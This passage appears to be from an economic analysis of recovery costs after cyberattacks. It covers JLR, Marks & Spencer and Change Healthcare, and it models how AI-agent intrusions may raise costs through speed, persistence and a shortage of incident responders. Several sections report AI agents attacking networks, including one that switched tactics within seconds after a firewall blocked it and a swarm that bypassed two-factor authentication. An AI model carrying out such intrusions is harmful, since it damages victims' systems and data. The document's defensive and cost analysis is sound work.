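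Marks & Spencer separately recorded £131.3 million of incident costs. It spent £109.3 million of this on the immediate response and restoring systems, and most of the rest on lawyers and other advisers. These costs and the fall in profit total about £443 million, of which insurance covered £100 million.

The company's headline profit figure fell by only £210 million, because it includes the insurance payment and leaves out the £131.3 million. Anyone using the headline fall as the cost of the attack would understate it by more than half. Early estimates may also have been too low. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience* quotes a range of £270 million to £440 million for the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the retailer Co-op combined. The rough total for Marks & Spencer alone is at the top of that range.

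These figures cover only the company itself. Its shipments to overseas franchise partners also fell, and those partners and its clothing suppliers probably lost income that doesn't appear in its accounts.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, owned by the US company UnitedHealth, carries claims and payments between insurers, pharmacies, doctors and hospitals. UnitedHealth disconnected Change Healthcare's systems on 21 February 2024. It restored electronic pharmacy claims after about two weeks and began reconnecting the medical claims network after about four, but some services took months to restore.

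UnitedHealth put the total impact of the Change Healthcare hack in 2024 at $3.09 billion, according to *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* in Becker's Hospital Review. Of this, $2.2 billion was direct response costs and $867 million was business disruption. The total excludes costs after 2024, such as those from any later lawsuits and from loans that customers failed to repay.

Customers such as medical practices could still treat patients but couldn't collect payment. Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive at the time, told the US Senate about pharmacists who had to submit claims by hand and a rural practice that struggled to pay its staff. UnitedHealth lent $9.03 billion to affected healthcare providers, who had repaid $4.5 billion by the end of the year.

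The $9 billion in loans shows the size of the cash shortage, not the amount lost. A clinic that receives a $100,000 insurance payment two months late loses only what it paid in interest and overtime while it waited, plus any claims it never managed to submit. A clinic that closed in the meantime lost much more. Nobody appears to have published a reliable total for these losses, so the $3.09 billion is only UnitedHealth's share of the cost.

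### Lost business compared with technical work

Lost business cost JLR and Marks & Spencer more than the entire response, but UnitedHealth's accounts have the opposite pattern.

| Company | Response and recovery costs | Lost business | Lost business as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLR | £260m | about £830m, modelled, UK factories only | 76% |
| Marks & Spencer | £131m | about £312m, including some unrelated costs | 70% |
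| UnitedHealth | $2.2bn | $867m | 28% |

The technical work accounts for even less than the middle column shows, because that column also includes lawyers and advisers. At Maersk, too, the consultants' labour was probably only a small part of the loss.

UnitedHealth is different partly because "direct response" is a broad heading that probably includes help for customers as well as repairs. Change also earns only a small fee for handling a claim, while the doctor is waiting for the whole payment, so most of the disruption falls on people outside the company when the system stops. If the table included their losses, lost business might well exceed direct response for UnitedHealth too.

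Downtime can be much cheaper for a company that keeps serving its customers. The attack on Marks & Spencer hit both its food business and its clothing and home business. The food shops stayed open and their sales grew, although the company had to throw away or mark down more food. Food profit fell by an amount equal to 0.5 percent of food sales, compared with nearly 7 percent for clothing and home. Cloudflare's clean-up after its 2023 intrusion occupied much of its technical staff for over a month, but its network kept running, so it had a large labour bill and lost little trade.

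A company whose only loss is stolen data may have no downtime. If the wholesaler's intruder had copied the customer list and left every system working, the company would still have paid about $200,000 for the investigation and clean-up but avoided the $540,000 interruption. Its legal costs might have been higher, especially if the data included medical or bank records. The Cyber Monitoring Centre attributed the vast majority of the JLR loss to missing production at the company and its suppliers, so a theft of data alone would have cost far less.

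This matters for AI agent intrusions because many of the documented ones look more like data theft than like the attack on JLR. The ShinyHunters affiliate's agents copied tokens and customer data, and Unit 42's account of the ten-hour attack doesn't mention encryption. No victim in these cases appears to have reported a closure lasting weeks. The JADEPUFFER agent did encrypt and delete data, but no victim has published what that cost in lost trade.

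### Why these cases don't measure an AI effect

People led all three of these attacks. UnitedHealth's chief executive blamed organised criminals, and The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that investigators now suspect Russian hackers of the JLR attack. The attackers may have used AI for some tasks, but there is no comparable group of victims against which to measure the difference it made.

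The cases are also well documented because they were so severe. A company that recovers in two days seldom publishes a quarterly breakdown of the damage, so treating JLR as a typical victim would overstate the usual losses. The cases are more useful for showing what happens when an attacker forces a large company to stop its main business. JLR would lose about as much production in a five-week stoppage caused by an agent as in one caused by a human intruder.

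The length of the stoppage depends partly on the victim. JLR chose to shut down its systems, which stopped production but may have prevented worse damage. A company with separate factory networks might have closed fewer plants, and one with poor backups might have stayed closed longer. The weekly loss of £108 million is therefore easier to apply to another attack on JLR than the length of the stoppage.

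### Common counting errors

Some sales that look lost are only delayed. JLR (2026) reported that its sales to dealers fell by 43 percent in October to December 2025 compared with a year earlier, while dealers' sales to customers fell by 25 percent. Dealers were probably selling cars they already had, so the first figure alone would exaggerate how many buyers JLR had lost by then.

The opposite mistake is to assume that all the sales come back. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's model included three months of catch-up production at 120 percent of the normal rate. But JLR (2026) reported selling 14.5 percent fewer cars to dealers in January to March 2026 than a year earlier. The retired Jaguar models and weak demand in China explain some of the drop and may hide a catch-up, but the figures show no clear sign of one. A careful analyst would track orders for several months after reopening and subtract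 from the loss only the sales that return.

Suppliers' losses belong in a national total but not in the victim's own. Even a national total should add up lost profit and fixed costs, as the centre's does, instead of missing sales. Suppose the wholesaler fails to sell a $1,000 boiler that it would have bought from the manufacturer for $700. The wholesaler loses $300. The manufacturer loses $700 of sales but saves $500 on materials, so it loses $200. Together they lose $500, but their missing sales add up to $1,700. If the customer buys a similar boiler from a competitor, the competitor's gain makes the country's loss smaller still.

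A loan, such as UnitedHealth's to healthcare providers or the one the state guaranteed for JLR, adds to the total only the interest and fees paid on it and any amount not repaid. A fall in annual profit can also overstate the cost, because the attack may explain only part of it. CBS News reports that UnitedHealth's profit fell by 36 percent to $14.4 billion in 2024. The attack accounted for well under half of that drop of about $8 billion.

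A fall in the share price isn't a cost of recovery. Investors sell partly because they expect the company to lose sales and spend money on repairs, so adding the fall to those costs counts the same damage twice. Investors may also be wrong, or be reacting to something else. Marks & Spencer's shares rose by around 4 percent on the morning it published its results for the year of the attack, but the rise didn't reduce its repair costs. Morningstar's *Marks & Spencer Earnings* judged the effects temporary and left its medium-term forecasts unchanged. A shareholder who sold at the bottom lost money, but that loss wasn't part of what the company spent to restore its systems.

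## Whether speed, persistence and volume make recovery dearer

The wholesaler's $740,000 recovery cost would be the same whether a person or an AI agent had used the stolen administrator's account. But an agent's speed could make recovery more expensive by letting it reach more systems before anyone stops it. Its persistence could add to the cost if it tries so many routes that it leaves more footholds and more evidence to examine. Volume could also raise costs if cheap agents attack so many companies at once that there aren't enough incident responders. That shortage would raise costs even for a company attacked by a human criminal.

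### IBM's extra million dollars

IBM's 2026 breach study offers the most direct comparison of costs, with averages of $6 million for AI-enabled breaches and $4.99 million for all breaches. It covered 602 organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries that were breached between March 2025 and February 2026, and SecureWorld describes it as based on interviews. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes the extra million to the attackers' AI, arguing that faster attacks leave less time to respond and so cause larger losses, but the breach study can't establish that AI caused the difference.

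The $4.99 million average includes the AI-enabled breaches, so comparing them with it understates the gap. If they made up a quarter of the sample, the other breaches averaged about $4.65 million, and the gap between the two groups is about $1.35 million. The true share is probably lower, because IBM says that one in four *malicious* breaches were AI-enabled, and some breaches are accidents. The gap is therefore between $1 million and $1.35 million.

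That correction makes AI look worse, but differences between the victims could explain much of the gap. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average of $11.5 million for US breaches, so the average elsewhere must be below $4.99 million. If the share of American victims were 16 percentage points higher among AI-enabled breaches than in the whole sample, that alone would account for the extra million.

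The mix of industries also affects the average cost. Suppose the 62 percent of AI-driven attacks that hit critical infrastructure cost $5.75 million each, the midpoint of the averages for financial services ($6.3 million) and energy ($5.2 million), and the rest cost the overall average. The AI-enabled group would average $5.46 million, nearly half of the way from the overall average to $6 million. This estimate is rough because critical infrastructure includes other industries and each industry's average already includes some AI-enabled breaches.

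The study also contains few cases that resemble an intrusion by an AI agent. According to Baker Donelson, 45 percent of the AI attacks were deepfake impersonations, 19 percent were AI-enabled malware and 19 percent were AI-generated phishing. AI attacks made up a quarter of the 602 breaches, or about 150, so the remaining 17 percent is about 26 breaches. IBM may have counted some agents as malware, but most of the $6 million average still comes from other kinds of attack. The data also stops in February 2026, months before several governments reported a rise in attacks by agents that autumn.

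### What attackers' speed does to the cost

Security companies have usually measured an intruder's speed by its breakout time, the time between first entering a network and first moving to another machine. Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* that the security company CrowdStrike is moving away from this measure because agents are outpacing it. In one case, a firewall or access control blocked an agent inside the network of an Argentine healthcare organisation. The agent switched tactics 29 seconds later and targeted the domain controller, the server that runs the central directory. Within another 17 minutes it had taken five credential hashes, scrambled passwords that an intruder can try to crack.

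The clean-up is much larger if the intruder reaches the central directory. The wholesaler would then have to replace all its credentials, for about $15,500 in labour, as well as rebuild one machine for about $2,000. It might also have to stay closed while the work was done.

But an intruder's speed adds to the cost only if the victim would have caught a slower intruder before it reached as many systems. Suppose an intruder could reach 200 of the wholesaler's systems, each costing $2,000 to clean. A person compromises one an hour, eight hours a day, while an agent compromises 20 an hour without a break.

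| Intruder cut off after | Systems a person reaches | Systems an agent reaches | Extra clean-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 20 | $38,000 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 160 | $304,000 |
| 30 days | 200 | 200 | None |

The extra cost peaks at $384,000 after ten hours, when the agent has reached all 200 systems and the person only eight. It then shrinks as the person catches up, and disappears after 25 days. The organisations in IBM's study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld. For a company that slow, the recovery cost hardly depends on whether the intruder needs ten hours or 25 days to reach every system.

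A faster response also saves more when the intruder is faster. The wholesaler would save $14,000 against the person and $280,000 against the agent by cutting its response time from eight hours to one. An alarm that wakes someone at night could therefore be worth paying for now, even if it wasn't before.

David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN in November 2026 about an even faster attack. More than 30 types of AI agent had probed the systems of a client he was helping, according to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* (2026). The agents used valid credentials and exploited a flaw in how the client's application handled two-factor authentication. They then copied a substantial amount of data and encrypted the entire file system, all within 14 minutes. The client noticed nothing for about four and a half hours, until its systems produced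 errors and restarted.

Nobody has independently verified this account, as IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) points out. The company's name, the flaw and the full extent of the theft aren't public, and there is no figure for the cost of recovery.

Even if every detail is right, the speed of the 14-minute intrusion may have added little to the client's costs. Its staff noticed nothing until the files were encrypted, and they would probably also have missed a person who spent a week doing the same things. The speed would have mattered much more at a company whose monitoring normally catches intruders within an hour or two.

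Other speed figures are even less useful for estimating a victim's costs. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said agentic adversaries complete full intrusions in minutes and that the company had tracked 26 of them in 30 days. That shows that fast attacks are no longer rare, but not what they cost. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) covers a different measure, how quickly attackers use a flaw. Among the exploited flaws CrowdStrike examined that had public exploit code, attackers used 91 percent within 48 hours, and the fastest took 35 minutes.

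This mostly affects how many companies suffer a break-in. It affects recovery in one case, when a company rebuilds a server from an old image and connects it to the internet before updating it. Someone may then attack the server again within hours.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, thinks the talk of speed is mostly marketing. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, published under the name MalwareTech (2026), Hutchins points out that self-spreading attacks go back to a worm released in 1988 and argues that the defences that stop them don't require AI. NotPetya supports part of this argument, because it contained no AI agent and still forced Maersk to reinstall 49,000 servers and PCs.

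NotPetya also shows that a fast attack can be extremely expensive. The main difference between an agent and a worm is that an agent can improvise. A worm built with two ways of spreading stops when both fail, whereas the agent in Argentina found another way within half a minute. So it's plausible that agents will make fast, wide intrusions more common, including at companies whose defences would have stopped a worm.

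### When a fast attack is cheaper to clean up

If a company discovers an attack on the day it happens, its responders can search one day of logs in detail instead of six months of them, and those logs probably still exist. Last night's backup is likely to be clean. The intruder has also had less time to read the company's email and learn which data would hurt it most.

In IBM's study, breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, and longer ones cost $5.65 million. This difference of $1.33 million is larger than the headline difference for AI-enabled breaches. Large and complicated breaches also take longer to contain, so shortening a breach wouldn't necessarily save that much. But the figures are evidence against the idea that a quick attack must be costly.

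However, victims won't necessarily notice an agent sooner just because it works fast. Ransomware is obvious to its victims, but an agent that copies a database in 20 minutes and leaves quietly could go unnoticed for as long as a human spy. If it also keeps a way back in, the company faces both the wide damage of a fast attack and the long investigation of a slow one.

### Whether persistence leaves more to clean up

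Boredom doesn't stop an agent from trying a thousand passwords or searching every file in a code repository. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen this in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that organises AI agents for hacking and was originally intended for authorised security tests. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's findings that the frameworks search exhaustively, learn at once from their failures and cost little to run. The agency warned that an agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

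An intruder that reads everything makes some shortcuts in a recovery riskier. Responders with too little time often leave obscure credentials until last because they think the intruder probably didn't find them. Cloudflare took a similar risk in 2023 when it didn't replace four credentials it believed nobody was using, and an intruder used them to get in. Responders should assume that such an intruder found every credential it could reach, so they need to replace more credentials after the same break-in.

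Persistence could also leave more footholds, as in the ten-hour attack that Unit 42 investigated, and a small increase in their number sharply reduces the chance of finding them all. There is little evidence that this is common. In the British cases, some attacks caused downtime on internet-facing services and others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Italy's national incident response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours. An estimate of recovery costs would need to compare the number of footholds per victim with the number a human intruder leaves, and neither agency seems to have done this.

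The British agency also found that the agents are noisy, which makes them easy to detect. It warned that this may change if the makers of future frameworks put more effort into stealth. The Italian team, by contrast, reported that each of an agent's actions looks like normal traffic on its own. Both findings can be true, because ten thousand file requests in a minute stand out even if each request looks normal.

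Noise can lower the cost of recovery by helping a company stop the agent earlier, with fewer systems to clean, but it also adds to the cost by giving responders more log entries to read. At Hugging Face, AI did most of that reading in hours. A company that can use AI in the same way probably saves more from earlier detection than it spends on the extra reading.

An attack on the University of Lugano in mid-November 2026 shows both effects. An agent apparently searched the university's network, exploited a flaw in software for making online forms and took data on about 8,000 users. Alan Valnegri, the university's operating director, thought the attack was automated because the logs showed the intruder opening all the files at the same time, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026).

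This pattern probably made the investigation simpler. A person browsing folders may open some files and ignore others, so responders have to work out whose data the intruder saw. If the intruder opened everything, responders know that everyone's data was exposed. The cost then shifts to notifying people, and Corriere del Ticino's *L'attacco hacker all'USI?* (2026) reports that the university warned all 8,000 users. Valnegri's greatest concern was identity theft, and users would bear much of that cost.

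### The Swiss cases

Lugano appears to be one of several cases that Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed. Its advisory of 24 November 2026, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, announced the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents and stated that they had compromised the victims' systems in every known case. Two days later, the agency's director, Florian Schütz, said there had been five attacks, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those three succeeded. The Hacker News reports no major disruptions.

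By 2 December the count was ten institutions attacked, but only three successfully. According to Netzwoche, one of six attacks on cantonal authorities succeeded, as did one on an IT service provider and one on an educational institution. Attacks on two financial companies failed. It's unclear why the number of successful attacks fell from four to three in a week. The agency may have changed its definition of success or reassessed a case.

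A success rate that can fall from 80 percent to 30 percent in a few days isn't much use for forecasting. The absence of major disruptions is more informative, because it suggests that these victims had to investigate, replace credentials and perhaps notify users, but avoided the weeks of closure that made the attack on JLR so expensive. A larger sample could still include such a closure.

The known cases also over-represent careless attackers. CrowdStrike's October report described four attackers, and the company could tell they were using agents because each had left its tools in a directory that anyone could read. A more careful operator would have hidden the tools, and the responders might have recorded the intruder as a person. Researchers may therefore overestimate how clumsy AI agents are.

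### How much the defenders' own AI saves

In IBM's study, breaches cost $1.93 million less on average at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work. That saving is almost twice the extra cost of an AI-enabled breach, but the comparison doesn't by itself show that the saving would outweigh the extra cost for a well-equipped company.

The $1.93 million has the same weakness as the extra million, though. A company that has put AI throughout its security operations probably also has more staff, better logs and tested backups, any of which would reduce the cost of a breach. A company that bought the software and changed nothing else should expect to save less. The two figures also come from comparisons of different groups, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the cost of an AI attack on an AI-equipped company.

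AI seems more useful for sorting evidence than for taking action. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. Martin reports that David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

Part of the reason is that mistakes hurt the defender more than the attacker. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker tries another one. If the wholesaler's agent wrongly cancels the warehouse system's credential, the warehouse closes, which costs the company $50,000 a day. The wholesaler could let an agent isolate a single laptop without approval, since a false alarm there would lose one person an hour's work, but it would want a human to approve anything that stops orders.

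### The October 2026 surge

On 29 October 2026, the Israeli incident response company Sygnia ran out of capacity. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that the company turned away as many victims that day as it had between January and June. They included a cryptocurrency company and an American firm facing a ransom demand.

Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports the results of the Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported dramatic increases in October, and many put the rise at between 30 and 100 percent.

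| Firm | What it counted | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times the previous October |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on the previous October |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on the previous October |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on the previous October, severe incidents level |
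| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on the previous October |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat on the previous October, billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat on the previous October |

The largest increases may exaggerate the rise in victims. GuidePoint counted calls, and a company that can't find help will keep calling other firms. If each response firm has a one in three chance of having a free team, a victim needs three calls on average. Calls across the industry could then triple without any more break-ins. Counts of incidents that a firm worked on avoid this problem, and most of them rose by less.

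The figures also cover all break-ins, not only those by AI agents. Many in the industry blame freely available AI hacking tools, but researchers had also used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Some European governments took websites offline on 21 October because of those flaws. In early November, British officials were still warning that experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, their agency described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The timing fits an AI explanation, but nobody has shown how much of the October surge agents caused.

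Rapid7's Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that AI-equipped hackers were overwhelming defenders, because the growth was in less serious intrusions. Such growth can lower the average cost of recovery. For example, if a firm handles 20 severe incidents that cost $1 million each and 80 minor ones that cost $50,000 each, the average is $240,000. If 41 more minor incidents arrive, the average falls to about $185,000, even though no victim's recovery has become cheaper and the total cost has risen by about $2 million. A fall like this could conceal any effect AI has on the cost of each recovery.

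Sophos reported the opposite pattern. If it billed 23 percent more hours for the same number of incidents, each incident took about 23 percent more work. For the wholesaler, that would add $46,000 to the $200,000 cost of investigation and clean-up. If the closure also lasted 23 percent longer, the wholesaler would lose another $115,000, and the total cost would rise by 22 percent to about $900,000.

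This is the closest thing in the survey to a measure of higher recovery costs, but it comes from one firm and one month. The extra hours might be due to agents touching more systems, but they might also be due to a few unusually large cases, work left over from September, or nervous clients asking for a second check.

### How a shortage raises delay and price

A response firm can't train an experienced investigator in a month. When demand rises, it can pay overtime or borrow staff from other work, and after that its clients have to wait. Waiting times grow much faster than demand once most teams are busy.

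Suppose a firm has ten teams, each job occupies one team for ten working days on average, and 70 percent of the teams are normally busy. If demand rises and stays higher, the average wait can be calculated with a standard formula from queueing theory, which assumes that calls arrive at random and that no caller gives up waiting.

| Rise in demand | Teams busy on average | Average wait for a team |
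|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.7 working days |
| 20% | 84% | 3 working days |
| 30% | 91% | 8 working days |
| 40% | 98% | 46 working days |
| 43% or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

A 30 percent increase, the low end of the range many firms reported, would add about seven working days to the wait. If the wholesaler stayed closed throughout, those days would add $350,000 to its original $740,000, an increase of nearly half. A surge of a few weeks would be too short to produce the longest waits in the table. In practice, firms also turn victims away, as Sygnia did, and those victims then join another firm's queue.

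The wholesaler's own staff can use some of the waiting time to disconnect systems, copy logs and check that the backups work. But they may not dare to reopen anything without expert advice, and useful logs may disappear before a responder arrives. If nobody has shut the intruder out properly, the delay also gives it more time to spread.

Higher prices probably matter less than delay. If responders' fees make up $100,000 of the wholesaler's costs and their rates double, the company pays another $100,000, the same as it loses in two days of closure. Paying double rates to get a team three days sooner would therefore be rational. Other victims can make the same calculation, which is how a shortage pushes prices up. The Reuters survey doesn't include what responders charged in October, so the price rise is reasonable to expect but undocumented.

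A company can reserve help in advance through a retainer, a contract that fixes the rates and usually promises a response within a set time. This works best when few other clients need help on the same day. GuidePoint's fivefold increase came from regular customers, so even established clients may have to compete with one another.

Criminals were overstretched too. Segal described an American firm that agreed to pay its ransom, and the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." A victim that pays to shorten its downtime may therefore still have to wait.

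It's unclear how long the shortage will last. Hogg (2026) reports in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* that Greg Davison spent a weekend in mid-November taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the response firms were at capacity. Palo Alto Networks warns that security teams will have to make structural changes to handle the workload, according to Jones (2026) in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*. Higher fees should attract more responders, and AI should let each of them handle more cases, but neither will help companies that need a team immediately.

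### Comparing matched incidents

The evidence is strongest for volume. Several firms reported more work than they could handle, and some victims couldn't hire the responders they called. Waiting raises a victim's costs because each idle day costs money, but it is uncertain how much of the surge agents caused. Agents' speed is well documented, and there is a clear reason why it should cost some victims more, but there is no measured difference in their bills. The evidence for persistence comes from a few detailed intrusions, though Sophos's extra hours may be a sign of a wider effect.

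Researchers could measure the effects of speed and persistence by comparing matched incidents. They would use the case files of a large response firm or insurer to pair each AI agent intrusion with a human one. The two victims in a pair should be in the same country and industry, be of similar size, and have had similar backups and monitoring before the attack. The attackers should have entered in a similar way and had the same aim, since a ransomware attack costs more than a quiet theft whoever carries it out. Both attacks should also have happened in the same month, because a victim may pay more when responders are scarce.

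The researchers should not match the pairs on how many systems the intruder reached or how long it went unnoticed. If agents make recovery more expensive by reaching more systems, comparing cases with equal numbers of systems would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. They could run that comparison afterwards as a separate test. If the extra cost disappeared, wider reach would explain it. If some remained, footholds or confusing evidence would be more likely causes.

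The researchers should also include break-ins that the victim stopped within minutes. A noisy agent that trips an alarm and reaches one laptop may never lead to an insurance claim or a large invoice. Leaving out such cases would make break-ins by agents look more expensive than they are. For each case, the researchers would record the total cost, the responders' hours, the credentials replaced, the machines rebuilt and the full days of trade lost.

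The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect. Recovery costs vary enormously, so suppose that one victim in a carefully matched pair still typically pays 2.7 times as much as the other for reasons unrelated to AI. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 17 pairs for a good chance of detecting that agents double the cost, about 48 to detect a 50 percent increase, and about 236 to detect a 20 percent increase. A few large response firms that pooled their cases from autumn 2026 might well have enough to detect the larger effects, if they could tell which intruders were agents.

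## Estimating a whole recovery

A hypothetical furniture maker has 600 staff, 120 servers and 1,000 credentials. It sells $100 million of furniture a year, or $400,000 each working day. For each working day it is closed, it loses those sales but saves $240,000 on wood, steel and freight, for a net loss of $160,000. All figures for this company are illustrative.

### What responders charge

The estimate assumes that outside responders charge $350 an hour. This rate is illustrative, and insurance claims allow only a rough check on it. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 US claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Among claims that included incident response, the median cost of the response was about $25,000, and the cost at the expensive end was around $480,000. At $350 an hour, those sums would buy about 70 hours and 1,370 hours. Both figures are plausible,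 but rates of $200 or $600 an hour would also give plausible figures.

An estimate for one company has to start from what the intruder did there, not from a sum of medians like these. Verizon also gives medians of $21,000 for restoring data, $90,000 for business interruption and $22,000 for liability to others. Together with incident response, they add up to $158,000, nearly twice the median claim of $83,000. The sum is too high because few claims include every kind of loss, and only about 10 percent include business interruption.

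The other main prices, taken from the earlier illustrative examples, are $135 to replace a credential, $4,000 to rebuild a server and $1,000 to inspect one.

### An agent intrusion, item by item

Suppose AI agents get into the furniture maker's network and reach 60 of its servers but none of its laptops. They could have read all 1,000 credentials. The company rebuilds those 60 servers and inspects the other 60. It closes for two days and then works at half its normal rate for four, so it loses the equivalent of four days of trade.

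| Term | Item | Illustrative quantity | Illustrative unit price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Outside responders | 400 hours | $350 | $140,000 |
| | Own IT staff | 250 hours | $100 | $25,000 |
| Credentials | Credentials replaced | 1,000 | $135 | $135,000 |
| Rebuilds and data | Servers rebuilt | 60 | $4,000 | $240,000 |
| | Servers inspected | 60 | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| | Restoring and re-entering data | 800 hours | $50 | $40,000 |
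| Downtime | Full days of trade lost | 4 | $160,000 | $640,000 |
| | Factory overtime | 600 hours | $50 | $30,000 |
| Legal and third-party costs | Lawyers | 150 hours | $500 | $75,000 |
| | People notified | 5,000 | $5 | $25,000 |
| | Customers compensated for late orders | 20 | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Subtotal | | | | $1,460,000 |
| Risk of a repeat | Chance of a second recovery | 7.1% | $1,460,000 | $104,000 |
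| Total | | | | $1,564,000 |

The risk of a repeat comes from footholds that responders miss. As in the earlier foothold example, the agents leave 20 and the rebuild destroys 17, so responders have a 14.3 percent chance of missing at least one of the other three. The estimate assumes that the intruder uses a missed foothold half the time and that the second recovery costs as much as the first. The company will pay either nothing or another $1.46 million for a repeat, which averages to $104,000 when weighted by probability.

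### The same company in three situations

In a milder version, a person breaks in and works slowly, and the monitoring software detects the intrusion early. The intruder has reached five servers and 100 credentials and left one foothold. Responders work 100 hours and IT staff work 50. The company rebuilds the five servers, inspects 15 others, spends 40 hours restoring data and loses half a day's trade. It pays lawyers for 30 hours but does not have to notify anyone.

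In a worse version, the agent's intrusion is the same, but the responders are busy and arrive a week late. The company doesn't dare reopen without them, so it loses five more days of trade.

| Term (all figures illustrative) | Human intruder, contained early | Agent intrusion | Agent intrusion, responders a week late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | $40,000 | $165,000 | $165,000 |
| Credentials | $13,500 | $135,000 | $135,000 |
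| Rebuilds and data | $37,000 | $340,000 | $340,000 |
| Downtime | $80,000 | $670,000 | $1,470,000 |
| Legal and third-party costs | $15,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Risk of a repeat | $4,600 | $104,000 | $104,000 |
| Total | $190,100 | $1,564,000 | $2,364,000 |

Recovering from the agent intrusion costs about eight times as much as recovering from the contained one because the agent intrusion reached further. Recovery would cost the same if a person had got as far.

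Downtime accounts for 43 percent of the difference between those two totals, and rebuilds and data for another 22 percent. But many documented agent intrusions involved stolen data and no long closure. If the agents only copied the furniture maker's data, and the company lost half a day's trade and delivered its orders on time, the total would fall to about $880,000. The company would still have to replace every credential and rebuild half its servers.

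The late responders add $800,000, or 51 percent, without the intruder doing anything more. That is nearly six times the responders' whole fee.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table varies one assumption at a time for the agent intrusion, keeping the others at their central values. The expected cost of a repeat intrusion rises and falls with the other costs.

| Assumption (illustrative) | Low | Central | High | Total at low value | Total at high value |
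|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full days of trade lost | 1 | 4 | 15 | $1.05m | $3.45m |
| Legal and third-party costs | $50,000 | $150,000 | $1m | $1.46m | $2.47m |
| Responders' hours | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | $1.49m | $1.79m |
| Servers rebuilt, the rest inspected | 20 | 60 | 120 | $1.44m | $1.76m |
| Footholds left after the rebuild | 0 | 3 | 10 | $1.46m | $1.75m |
| Cost per credential | $50 | $135 | $300 | $1.47m | $1.74m |
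| Responders' hourly rate | $250 | $350 | $600 | $1.52m | $1.67m |

The estimate depends far more on the number of days lost than on anything else, and least on the responders' hourly rate, which is the hardest price to determine. An estimator who is short of time will therefore improve the estimate more by asking the factory manager how long production could run without the ordering system than by refining the hourly rate.

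The wide range for lost days is reasonable because companies tend to underestimate how long recovery will take. Hinton (2026), in *Recovery Took Twice As Long As Planned. Nobody Priced For That*, reports on a survey of 3,200 IT and security managers for Cohesity, which sells backup software. About three-quarters of the organisations that suffered a serious attack and an interruption missed their recovery time objective, the deadline a company sets itself for restoring its systems. On average, recovery took nearly twice as long as planned. If the furniture maker lost eight days instead of four, its total would rise to $2.25 million.

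The lowest estimate for the agent intrusion sets every assumption to its low value, and the highest sets every assumption to its high value. The contained intrusion uses the same price ranges with smaller quantities. Its low estimate includes no lost trade, and its high estimate includes two lost days. In the late-responder version, the company loses between one and five days of trade while it waits, depending on how much it can do by hand.

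| Situation (illustrative) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intruder, contained early | $0.06m | $0.19m | $0.72m |
| Agent intrusion | $0.59m | $1.56m | $5.9m |
| Agent intrusion, responders a week late | $0.75m | $2.36m | $6.7m |

The assumptions aren't independent, because an intruder who reaches more servers also sees more credentials and more customer data, and keeps the company closed for longer. The high values are therefore more likely than they would be if each assumption varied separately.

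### Why the average is higher than the typical bill

An agent intrusion can cost at most about $1 million less than the central estimate, but it can cost more than $4 million above it. Real recovery costs are lopsided in the same way.

For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos surveyed 2,158 organisations in 17 countries that ransomware had hit in the previous year. It asked them to estimate the cost of recovery, including downtime, staff time, equipment and lost opportunities but excluding any ransom. The mean was $1,700,200 and the median was $375,000. Recovery cost less than $1 million for 71 percent of the victims, so most spent much less than the mean, which Sophos calls the "typical recovery bill".

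Sophos also published the share of victims in each cost bracket. If we assume each victim's cost was at the middle of its bracket, the mean is $1.67 million, very close to the published mean. The same calculation shows how much each bracket contributes to the mean.

| Recovery cost | Share of victims | Share of the total cost |
|---|---|---|
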